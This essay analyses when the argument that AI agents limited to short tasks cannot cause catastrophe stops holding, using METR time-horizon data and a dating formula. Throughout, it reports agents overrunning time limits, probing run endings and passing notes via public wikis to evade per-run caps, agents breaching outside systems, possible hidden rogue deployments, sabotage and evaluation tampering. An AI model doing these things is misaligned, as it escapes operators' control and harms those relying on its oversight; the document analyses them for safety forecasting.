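# Estimating when short task horizons stop making AI agents safe

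## The claim that agents limited to hours are safe, and the measure used to date it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works toward a goal by taking actions, such as running code or searching the web, and reading the results. Agents now finish work that would take a skilled person hours or days. The most serious worries about them are catastrophes, such as an agent developing a biological weapon or copying itself from machine to machine outside human control. According to the short-episode argument, current agents are safe from causing such catastrophes because doing so would take far more work than the short stretches they can complete or their operators allow.

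METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that agents can complete, and this length has been doubling every few months. If the doubling continues, agents will eventually complete tasks as long as a catastrophe requires, and the argument will fail. The argument's expiry date is the date on which this happens.

Written out, the argument runs:

1. Causing a catastrophe takes a long stretch of coherent work, at least as long as some length *T*.
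2. Agents fail at tasks longer than some length *h*.
3. At present, *h* is shorter than *T*.
4. So present agents cannot cause a catastrophe.

*T* is the failure threshold, the task length at which the argument no longer holds. The date estimate depends on how *h* compares with *T*.

The argument depends on the word "coherent". If someone could split a catastrophic project into a thousand independent one-hour pieces, a thousand copies of an agent that can work for only an hour could complete it, whatever the value of *T*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the nonprofit posts its results, counts a thousand one-hour math problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only makes sense to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. The argument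 holds only if dangerous projects are more like the debugging than the math problems. The agents must also be working alone, because a person who plans the project and hands out the pieces supplies the coherence that the agents lack.

The definition above covers two different limits. In the capability form, agents can't do long work because they lose track of the task, give up, or make a mistake they never recover from. In the permission form, they may be able to do long work, but someone stops them after an hour. A trend in capabilities applies directly only to the capability form. A one-hour cap stays in place when a better model comes out, until an operator decides to lift it, and a growth curve can't predict when that will happen.

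### Where the idea comes from

The permission form has a precursor in Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler was responding to a picture of advanced AI as a single agent with open-ended goals, which would protect itself and gather resources because those things help with almost any goal. He proposed thinking of AI instead as a collection of services, each delivering a bounded result within bounded time and resources. He argued that, however intelligent a system is, if it is optimized for an episodic task with a limited time horizon, it need not have any use for self-preservation or extra resources, and pursuing them would make it worse at the task.

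Drexler's claim is stronger than a promise to switch the agent off after an hour. A time cap removes the opportunity to carry out harmful long-range plans, whereas Drexler's design is supposed to leave out the motive. Neither safeguard depends on the agent being bad at long tasks, so longer task horizons don't undermine either. The weak point, as Drexler noted, is that the organizations or AI agents that employ such services could quite naturally pursue power and resources themselves, combining short, bounded tasks into a long, unbounded effort.

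The capability form owes more to Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people in all areas, and Ngo wanted to replace that single threshold with a scale. A "t-AGI" is a system that, on most cognitive tasks, beats most human experts who have time *t* to do them. A one-second AGI would beat them at trivia and recognizing objects in pictures, a one-hour AGI at exams and short articles, a one-month AGI at founding a startup or supervising a large project, and a one-year AGI at basically everything. Ngo ordered tasks by time because staying coherent over long periods is hard even for humans, longer episodes take a model further from anything in its training data, and training on long tasks takes more compute and calendar time.

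One commenter on the post objected that task length is the wrong measure. The commenter expected AI to be able to summarize a 10,000-page book soon, which would take a person a month, but thought that inventing a new kind of laser sensor, also a month's work, would stay out of reach of language models without new algorithms. Ngo agreed that AI would not become able to do all one-month tasks at once, but still expected this to happen closer together in time than one would otherwise guess. Anyone who uses a single task length to date the end of the short-episode argument is assuming that Ngo is at least roughly right.

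The same comment thread contains an early version of the dating calculation. Asked when AI would act coherently over several days, Ngo treated the systems of the time as one-second AGIs, took a day to be about 10,000 seconds, and guessed at a tenfold increase every 18 months, which is a doubling about every five and a half months. Four tenfold steps take six years, so Ngo answered six to seven years, but called the growth rate a rough guess that could easily double or halve. Another commenter replied that the growth would speed up as AI began to do AI research.

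### How METR measures a task horizon

Ngo proposed a scale but had no measurements. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) credited Ngo with the idea in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and built a test around it. Their measure, which METR still uses, is the 50% horizon, the time a human expert needs for tasks at which an agent succeeds half the time.

The researchers began with 170 tasks, nearly all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run about thirty times faster.

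The researchers then timed professionals with about five years' experience on average, who made over 800 attempts lasting a total of 2,529 hours. The paper's first version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), reports that for the main set of tasks, the experts worked in the same computing environment as the agents, recorded their screens so that reviewers could catch cheating, and earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating the others' times. A task's length is generally the geometric mean of the successful times. If three experts complete a task in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, its length is 60 minutes. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to use their own estimates.

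Agents then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each, and an automatic grader scored every attempt. Where a task has a continuous score, the researchers set a pass mark at human level, so that each attempt ends up as a success or a failure. Finally they fitted a curve for each agent:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here *p* is the probability that the agent succeeds at a task of human length *t*, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. β measures how steeply success drops as tasks get longer.

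Suppose, for example, that an agent attempts each of four tasks eight times. The tasks take experts 15 minutes, 1 hour, 4 hours and 16 hours, and the agent succeeds 7, 5, 3 and 1 times. Each task is four times as long as the last, so the lengths are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and the successes fall off symmetrically around the midpoint of that scale, 2 hours. The best-fitting curve therefore crosses 50% at 2 hours. This is the agent's 50% horizon, even though it never attempted a 2-hour task. The fitted success rates at the four lengths are about 87%, 65%, 35% and 13%.

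This agent still has about a one-in-eight chance at a task eight times longer than its horizon. "Agents fail at tasks longer than *h*" is therefore a loose way of putting things, since the horizon marks a point on a slope. (How rare success has to be before it counts as safe is a question about which success rate to use.)

The slope also averages over tasks that differ a great deal. METR gives the example of GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. This matters for the short-episode argument because a dangerous project of length *T* might be easy for agents relative to its length, and they would then complete it before the average curve reaches *T*.

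Equal multiples of human time are not always equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data from 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes the fitted line was nearly flat, so longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Outside that range, difficulty rose in a nearly straight line. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Any plausible failure threshold is well above half an hour, so this affects the interpretation of past growth more than the method itself.

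### Three meanings of "hours"

People often misread METR's plot because the measures behind it are complex, according to MIT Technology Review, as cited in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Part of the difficulty is that "an agent that can do eight hours" might refer to any of three things. The task horizon counts hours of *human* work. Run length is the clock time the agent spends. A time cap is the clock time after which a person or timer stops the agent.

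METR says the horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write in one go what a person would write, test and rewrite.

Run lengths can be strikingly short. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, gave three recent agents 222 tasks drawn from 18 existing benchmarks, removed the benchmarks' own time limits, and let the agents decide when they had finished. The median run lasted 13 minutes for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, 10 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 6 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of the tasks are exam questions or small computer chores, so these medians don't tell us how an agent would spend its time on a week-long project. But in an earlier round of the study, the agents had to rebuild whole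 programs from scratch, which can take people hours or days. GPT-5.5 spent 17.5 minutes on average and Claude Opus 4.8 spent 85. (They passed only 60% to 65% of the tests on average, so this was not days of finished work in a quarter of an hour.)

An agent can run for a long time without doing much work. The researchers also asked the agents to keep going for set periods, from about a minute to 60 hours. When they asked for a run about sixteen times longer, Astra ran about twelve times longer, and its score improved on only 23% of tasks. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs they could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then slept.

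This matters most for the permission form, because a cap limits clock time, and how much work fits under it depends on the agent's speed. If an agent works five times as fast as an expert, an eight-hour cap leaves room for a task that would take the expert 40 hours. The capability trend therefore affects the permission form indirectly, since faster and more capable agents can weaken the protection an unchanged cap offers.

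Who enforces the limit also matters. On the shortest request for each task, Fable exceeded the requested time in 79% of runs, typically taking 1.8 times as long as asked. Telling an agent to stop after an hour evidently does not ensure that it stops, so a serious cap needs a timer that the agent cannot access. Even then, the cap applies only to a single run. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko mention a public investigation into agents that probed when their runs would end and used public wikis to share information from one run to another. The agents are believed to come from OpenAI's internal runs. Agents that can share information this way can continue a project beyond the time limit on any one run.

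### The dating formula

For the capability form, getting from a horizon to a date takes one line of algebra. Let *h* be the current horizon and *D* the doubling time, the calendar time in which the frontier horizon doubles. After a further time *s*, the horizon will be *h* × 2^(*s*/*D*). The argument fails when this reaches *T*. Setting the two equal and solving for *s* gives

$$\text{expiry date} = \text{today} + D \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{T}{h}\right)$$

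The logarithm is the number of doublings still to go, and *D* is how long each one takes.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these put the best agents' time horizon at about a working week, doubling every 3.6 months. If we round these figures to 40 hours and 4 months, and assume purely for illustration that a catastrophe takes 640 hours of expert work, the threshold is sixteen times the current horizon. Reaching it would take four doublings, or 16 months, so counting from December 2026, the argument would expire in April 2028.

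Strictly speaking, the count should start from the release date of the agent that supplies *h*, because Kwa and colleagues plot horizons against release dates. METR also warns against treating its results as a complete record of the most capable models. If a better agent exists that METR has not measured, the real date is earlier. The formula also assumes that *D* is constant. If growth speeds up, as the second commenter on Ngo's post expected, the date is earlier still.

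Someone who gets a length wrong by some factor *k* can read off the damage from the same formula. Replace *T* with *kT*, and the logarithm of the product splits into a sum:

$$D \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{kT}{h}\right) = D \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{T}{h}\right) + D \times \log_2 k$$

An error of a factor of *k* in the threshold or the horizon moves the date when the argument expires by *D* × log₂(*k*), whatever the values of *T* and *h*. The argument expires later if the true threshold is higher than the estimate, and sooner if the true horizon is longer.

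| Error in a length (*k*) | Shift if *D* is 4 months | Shift if *D* is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 months | 7 months |
| 5 times | 9 months | 16 months |
| 10 times | 13 months | 23 months |
| 100 times | 27 months | 47 months |

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) provides real values of *k*. It reworks METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between experts would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which shifts the date by just under five months at a four-month doubling time. METR's method also ignores failed human attempts. Including them raises the horizons by 28% to 47% and brings the date forward by about two months or less.

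The choice of people to time makes a bigger difference. When Kwa and colleagues tried out tasks from their own code base, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained the code. METR's horizons are closer to contractor hours. Someone who estimated *T* in the hours of experienced insiders and compared it with METR's figures would put the expiry date 9 to 17 months too early, assuming a four-month doubling time. Estimating *T* in contractor hours too would remove this error, because only the ratio of *T* to *h* enters the formula.

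Errors in the doubling time behave differently, because they scale the whole wait. If *D* is seven months instead of four, the example's sixteen months become twenty-eight. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but could not test for one bias. If METR happened to get stronger experts for its harder tasks, the long tasks would look shorter than they should, but the short ones would not. That would bend the trend as well as shift it, so no single *k* would correct it.

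The threshold *T* is much harder to estimate than any of this, since nobody can time experts at causing a catastrophe. But the date depends on the logarithm of *T*, so large errors in *T* shift it less than one might expect. With a four-month doubling time, an estimate of *T* that is ten times too low makes the date 13 months too early, and one that is a hundred times too low makes it a little over two years too early.

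## Setting the task length at which the argument fails

Estimating when the short-episode argument will stop holding requires choosing a failure threshold *T*, because the date depends on how many doublings separate *T* from the current horizon. The choice has to start from a particular harm, since "catastrophe" is too vague to have a task length. For example, one can at least try to list what an agent would have to do to keep itself running outside its developer's control.

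Adding up the hours on such a list gives the wrong number. An agent that can do 40 hours of coherent work can also get through 1,000 hours of work, provided that the work comes in pieces of 40 hours or less and that a fresh copy can take over each piece from written notes. The obstacle is the longest piece that nobody can split. And when there are several ways to cause the same harm, an agent needs only one of them, so the easiest way sets the threshold. In symbols:

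$$T = \min_{\text{plans}}\ \max_{\text{steps in the plan}}\ t$$

Here *t* is the time an expert would need for a step, once the plan has been split as far as possible. Suppose plan A has steps of 10, 60 and 300 hours, and plan B has steps of 40, 90 and 120 hours. The longest step is 300 hours in plan A and 120 in plan B, so *T* is the smaller of the two, 120 hours. The plans' total lengths, 370 and 250 hours, don't affect *T*. If someone then finds a way to split plan B's 120-hour step in half, *T* falls to 90 hours.

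Planning and fitting the finished pieces together also count as steps, and either could easily be the longest. Step lengths have to be measured as METR measures them, in the hours a skilled contractor new to the project would need. Each step also has to be compared with the agent's horizon for that kind of work, because METR expects horizons on economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. An agent that can handle a week of programming may fail at a much shorter task that involves dealing with suspicious people.

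### What the harms would require

Of the harms that evaluators study, automated AI research has the clearest link to task length. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the extreme case, recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. METR worries about AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, which could come earlier. It treats this as a precursor to catastrophe because the resulting systems could cause or worsen many other risks if someone stole them or handled them carelessly.

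The obvious candidate for the hardest step is a research project. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* discusses agents that match human researchers on challenging projects lasting months. It notes that, in some economic models, automating AI research would produce many years of progress in months. A working month is about 167 hours, so a three-month project that nobody could split into shorter tasks would put *T* at about 500 hours.

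Rogue replication is METR's name for AI systems acquiring and maintaining the resources they need to run without humans, and evading attempts to shut them down. Its task length is harder to set because the work has no natural end. An agent might get started quickly, but it would then have to keep operating while police and fraud investigators looked for it, and each move would depend on how they had responded to the last. The relevant length is the longest stretch over which the agent has to keep track of all this, and nobody has timed a human expert doing anything similar.

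Sabotage may not need a long task. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes Anthropic's description of the risk, autonomous actions that "contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". An agent can contribute to such an outcome without doing all the work that leads to it. If it spent an hour quietly weakening a security check that people then relied on for a year, its own task would still be only an hour long.

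### Thresholds that METR and Anthropic have used

In November 2025, METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model with a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes. METR projected that the horizons of OpenAI's models would stay below 20 hours for the next six months unless the trend broke. It thought even a 20-hour horizon was too short for a model to pose catastrophic risks through automated research or rogue replication.

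METR explained why by describing what an agent at that level would still get wrong. It would probably fail more than half the time at tasks that take an expert over 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it, or writing a program that tells people when and where to stargaze. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed all five attempts at the stargazing program. An agent at that level would also fail more than a fifth of the time at some day-long tasks.

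For automated research, METR's reasoning turns on how much time people spend checking. Suppose an AI writes code instantly, but an engineer still needs a fraction *r* of the original time to review, correct and understand it. The engineer can then speed up by at most a factor of

$$\frac{1}{r}$$

If checking an agent's work takes a fifth as long as doing the work by hand, the speedup can be at most fivefold. METR thinks detailed checking likely takes more than a tenth as long, at least in some areas, so a tenfold speedup would need agents that can do nearly all the engineering with very little oversight. METR did not expect agents that fail half the time at 20-hour tasks to be able to do this.

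On rogue replication, METR pointed to the opposition an agent would face and to agents' poor performance outside tests. Earlier agents could solve many hour-long coding challenges but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organizing a simple party.

Both reasons are about reliability more than task length. The 20-hour figure came from METR's projection of the time horizon models might reach in six months, and METR then asked whether an agent at that level would be dangerous. The answer therefore gives only a lower bound on *T* and doesn't show how far above 20 hours the threshold lies. The bound also no longer offers reassurance about the best agents, because Kinniment and colleagues now estimate their time horizon at about a working week.

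METR's earlier verdict on GPT-5, in August 2025, didn't set a fixed task length either. METR found that further "incremental" development of similar models was unlikely to pose these risks, and it defined incremental as an improvement no greater than the one from o3, an earlier OpenAI model, to GPT-5. By November it had dropped this definition as circular, because limiting how much the models improve already assumes most of the forecast's answer. METR switched to a fixed period of calendar time.

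In October 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, set a checkpoint at software tasks lasting two to eight hours. The checkpoint was an early marker of autonomy and did not mean Anthropic expected a catastrophe at eight hours.

Anthropic's own models had probably passed the task length at which the argument fails by February 2026. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra. METR's collection then had 19 software tasks estimated to take more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably.

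After the checkpoint, Anthropic needed another argument that the model was safe. In its February 2026 risk report, it concluded that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* responded that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

Anthropic's current policy, in force since July 2026, defines its threshold for automated research by the speed of progress. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a model meets the threshold when Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to advance at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and when AI doing the research plausibly explains the speedup. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it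 already has.

Cotra's evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main finding, as Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that capabilities are advancing at roughly twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025 (with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI is probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

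If the finding is right, the threshold for automated research depends heavily on how much acceleration counts as harmful. Agents with horizons of about a week may already have doubled the pace of progress. A tenfold speedup for researchers is a much higher bar and a somewhat different quantity, and METR's finding is not evidence that anyone has reached it. Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which suggests that even specialists are poor at predicting how agents with a given horizon will affect the pace of research.

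METR itself now considers more than capability. Its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes looking at a developer's past incidents, whether its agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much those agents speed up its research. A task horizon helps answer the last two questions but isn't enough to answer either.

### Whether harm needs long tasks

Serious harm doesn't always require a long stretch of coherent work. In 2026, AI agents breached computer systems outside the companies that ran them. METR investigated one of these hacking incidents, which involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The breaches refute the loose claim that agents with limited horizons are harmless, but not the claim about catastrophe, because breaking into a system falls far short of holding on to power or resources against people trying to take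 them back.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is harder to dismiss. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part and gave METR access to their most capable internal models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the conclusion was that agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. The longest horizon METR had measured on a public model at the time was about 12 hours, although the internal models may have been better.

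Only a few months earlier, METR had judged 20 hours too short for rogue replication. The two judgments are compatible, because starting a small group of hidden agents is much easier than keeping it running once people are looking for it. But for the argument to cover every rogue deployment, including small ones inside a company, *T* would have to be about 12 hours, and the argument would have stopped holding in early 2026.

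A short horizon is even less reassuring when a person is involved. OpenAI treated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as having "High" capability in biology and released it with extra safeguards, although its horizon was under three hours. A person trying to make a weapon can supply the long plan and use the model for the parts they don't understand. The short-episode argument assumes that agents work alone, which excludes such cases, so the date when it stops holding is unrelated to when this kind of misuse becomes dangerous.

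METR left sabotage out of the November 2025 evaluation because it had found it hard to decide which kinds to cover, and thought that a convincing assessment might need much closer work with the developer. The 20-hour figure therefore doesn't apply to sabotage. METR did consider whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max might have tampered with its own evaluation. It thought this unlikely, partly because the model was unreliable on longer tasks and partly because of evidence that current agents are bad at hiding sophisticated reasoning from monitors. The second reason matters more for a short act of sabotage, where the hard part for the agent would be concealment. Agents might get better at concealment well before or well after they can handle longer tasks.

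So the argument is strongest where an agent must keep a large project going by itself, either against opposition or by building on its own earlier results. Rogue replication and fully automated research are both such projects, provided that nobody can break them into short pieces.

### Whether long projects are many short ones

Cotra suspects that people can break up most long projects. A one-hour task, such as debugging a failing test, is nearly impossible to divide among people because the right next action depends on everything that has happened so far. An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, has parts, but they depend on each other. Whoever writes the game's rules needs to know how the graphics work, so the quickest way to finish is probably for one person to do it all in a day.

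By contrast, a team with a month of work to do on an online shop can write a design document, give the checkout to one person and the inventory to another, and finish sooner than any of them would alone. Projects that take years of work almost always have milestones and several people working in parallel. Cotra concludes that very few year-long projects are single tasks in the way that an hour-long bug fix is. A mathematician's year-long struggle with one conjecture might be an exception.

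If an extreme version of this is true, then agents that can consistently do tasks of, say, 80 hours could make continuous progress on projects of any size. Some agents would manage the project by dividing it into pieces, and others would do the pieces. They would all keep records good enough that no single agent had to remember the whole project.

The 80 hours is Cotra's illustration, not a measurement. It is based on the observation that work becomes easier to divide somewhere between a day and a month. Cotra's threshold also requires AI agents to complete tasks of that length "consistently", so a 50% horizon of 80 hours wouldn't be enough. The threshold would be higher on METR's usual measure, by an amount that depends on the success rate a project needs.

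There is some evidence that agents can already do more than their horizons suggest. Cotra cites agents that wrote a C compiler (a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run) and ported a large game, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than most people had expected. But the jobs were extremely well specified, so the agents didn't have to work out what to build. Anthropic also says its agents now delegate hours of work to other agents.

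Cotra doubts that the extreme version fully works. Even in carefully tracked projects, it helps a lot when everyone has a feel for the whole project, which written tickets don't fully capture. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for people without that feel to carry it out might take two months. Agents would have some advantages over human teams, because they are cheaper and far more patient, and could write much more documentation. Cotra thinks the approach might still work surprisingly well for many software projects, but is unsure how far it will go over the next several months.

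The two-month example shows how to combine the argument and the doubt. If a six-month project splits into 80-hour pieces, but working out how to split it takes two months, then planning is the longest step and *T* is about 330 hours. That is well below the 1,000 hours of the whole project but four times Cotra's 80. An agent that could do every piece still couldn't do the planning, unless it could divide that up too.

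METR's rule on what counts as one task doesn't resolve this. METR excludes only work that people can trivially split, such as the thousand math problems or a search for needles in a haystack of ten million words. Cotra's month-long projects still count as long tasks under this rule, because splitting them takes a design document and a good deal of coordination. If agents turn out to be good at that coordination, someone who used the same rule to set *T* would set it too high.

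The haystack example also implies that the answer depends on the kind of harm. Searching a large body of code for a security flaw seems fairly close to looking for a needle, so many agents could do it in parallel. Staying hidden from investigators seems much harder to divide, since an agent handling one piece needs to know what the others have revealed. AI research is probably somewhere in between, because many experiments can run in parallel but a few decisions depend on all the results.

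One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring a task by the calendar time a large team would need, which Cotra calls "team time", instead of the time one person would need working alone. A school test with 100 questions of 30 seconds each takes one person 50 minutes, but a hundred people could finish it in 30 seconds, which is a better guide to how hard the test is. For the mathematician with the conjecture, a large team might save very little time, so the team time would stay close to a year.

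Team time can still be longer than the longest single step. If a project has three 50-hour steps and each needs the result of the one before, even a very large team takes 150 hours, but agents that pass on good notes would only have to manage 50 hours at a stretch. So team time leaves out the work that people can do in parallel but still counts work they must do in sequence, as well as any hours lost to coordination. It would also be expensive to measure, since timing ten people for 150 hours means paying for 1,500 hours of work. Anyone who estimates *T* in team time must also convert the horizon to team time. For tasks of an hour or so this changes little, because a team can't do them much faster than one person, but for tasks of several weeks it could shorten the measured horizon considerably.

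Here is how far the different answers are from a horizon of 40 hours, using a working year of 2,000 hours:

| What the hardest step is | *T* in hours | Doublings from 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| An 80-hour piece, with easy planning | 80 | 1.0 |
| Two months of planning for a six-month project | 330 | 3.0 |
| A three-month research project that nobody can split | 500 | 3.6 |
| A year-long project that nobody can split | 2,000 | 5.6 |

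The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 25, which is less than five doublings. With a doubling time of four months, the disagreement about dividing projects moves the estimated date by about a year and a half.

### The longest task that fits under a time cap

The permission form of the argument, in which someone stops the agent after a set time, needs a different calculation. Let *c* be the cap in clock hours, and let *v* be the agent's speed advantage, the number of hours of expert work it gets through in one hour. To finish a task, the agent must both be capable of it and have enough time. The longest task it can complete is therefore

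$$L = \min(h,\ v \times c)$$

where *h* is the horizon as before. In the earlier example of an eight-hour cap and a fivefold speed advantage, *v* × *c* is 40 hours. That happens to match the current horizon of about a working week, so at this speed a cap above eight hours adds no protection at all today, and a lower cap does add some. The table shows how this changes as horizons and speeds grow.

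| Cap | *h* = 40 hours, *v* = 5 | *h* = 160 hours, *v* = 5 | *h* = 160 hours, *v* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 hours | 5 hours | 20 hours |
| 8 hours | 40 hours | 40 hours | 160 hours |
| 24 hours | 40 hours | 120 hours | 160 hours |

Quadrupling the horizon makes no difference under the one-hour and eight-hour caps. Quadrupling the speed as well makes them four times weaker.

An operator who wants to keep agents below a threshold *T*, whatever their horizon, can choose a cap shorter than *T*/*v*. For a threshold of 80 hours, the cap must be under 16 hours if the speed advantage is fivefold and under four hours if it is twentyfold.

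The speed advantage is the weak point in this calculation. METR doesn't publish exact times for its agents, because these vary greatly with the company that serves the model and the set-up around it. An operator can raise *v* without any new capability by moving the same model to a faster service. And *v* can be well above five. In Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's study, GPT-5.5 rebuilt programs in an average of 17.5 minutes each, although they failed many of the tests. If a person would need eight hours for one of these programs, the agent was working about 27 times as fast.

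Under a cap, the argument fails only when both terms in the formula have reached *T*, which requires a horizon of at least *T* and a speed advantage of at least *T*/*c*. It therefore fails on the later of the two dates, and METR's trend gives only the date for the horizon. With an eight-hour cap and a threshold of 80 hours, the argument would hold until agents worked ten times as fast as people, however long their horizons became.

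A cap on the length of each run doesn't limit a project that agents continue from one run to the next. If Cotra is right about dividing projects, agents that work five times as fast as people could complete a project of any size in 16-hour runs, as long as each run does an 80-hour piece of human work and leaves notes for the next. To prevent this, an operator would also have to stop agents from passing notes between runs. That rule would also block long projects that people want, because agents need the same notes to do them.

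## Measuring how long a task agents can complete now

The date formula also needs *h*, the horizon of the best agents today. Unlike the failure threshold, *h* comes from experiments, but they leave a wide range of possible values. These are some of METR's readings since early 2025:

| Agent | When METR first reported a horizon | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 1.0 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
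| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Best agents, including GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about 40 hours | |

The first four rows use the values METR published in January 2026 with TH1.1, its task suite at the time. These values are probably a little high for the newer agents, because in March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent horizons by up to about a fifth. The last row is the update by Kinniment and colleagues. Faisal, citing The Information, gives its result as about a work week, without an interval.

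METR's estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose about 55%, from 2 hours and 17 minutes to 3.6 hours, after METR added 73 tasks to its suite, removed 15 and revised 53. The same revision lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%. METR also switched to different software for running the agents, but this made much less difference. Some of the jump from 12 hours in February to 40 in November may likewise come from TH2, the new task suite METR used for the November update.

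METR calculates the intervals by resampling. It redraws groups of related tasks at random from its own suite, then tasks within each group, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve each time. The interval covers the middle 95% of the results, so it mainly shows how much the estimate would change if METR had happened to choose other tasks. For Opus 4.6, the top of the interval is about 12 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the expiry dates calculated from the two ends are 13 months apart.

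### Too few long tasks

Opus 4.6's interval is so wide because TH1.1 has few tasks near the model's horizon. Of the 228 tasks, 31 take eight hours or more, and none takes over 30 hours. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. The original suite had the same weakness at shorter lengths. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best agents of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range that contained just 14 tasks.

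An agent near the top of the suite passes many of the longest tasks, so there is little data to show where its success rate drops to one half. The answer then depends on the slope of the fitted curve, β, and the easier tasks largely determine the slope. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks, which is odds of 4 to 1. If the fitted curve passes through that point, then, with *h* in hours,

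$$\beta \log h = \log 4, \qquad\text{so}\qquad h = 4^{1/\beta}$$

The horizon is 5.7 hours with a β of 0.8 and 10 hours with a β of 0.6, a shallower slope, although the agent is no better at one-hour tasks in the second case.

In a research note that METR (2026) published in March, Alexander Barry changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. This better record lowered the horizon from 12 hours to 9. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there count heavily against any steep curve. Those failures make the fitted curve shallower, and it therefore reaches 50% success at a longer task length.

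METR (2026) had acknowledged in January that a more flexible curve would be better, and said it had kept the simple one partly to make the method easy to understand. When Barry tried other curves, the reasonable ones lowered recent agents' horizons by up to 35%. The one that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit gives every agent the same slope and puts Opus 4.6's horizon at a little over 8 hours. Fithian later improved on its predictions by also allowing the relation between human time and difficulty to be nonlinear.

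Removing tasks can change the estimated horizon even more than changing the curve does. About 15% of TH1.1 is public, and without those tasks Opus 4.6's horizon falls from just under 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes, while most other agents' horizons change by 5% to 10%. Nearly all of the drop comes from the five tasks in RE-Bench, a public set of AI research problems. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of them, which Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized the answers. Barry thinks the high scores are legitimate, since Opus 4.6 generally does well on optimization problems, and that they show how much a handful of tasks can change an estimate.

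### How the scoring of cheating changes the horizon

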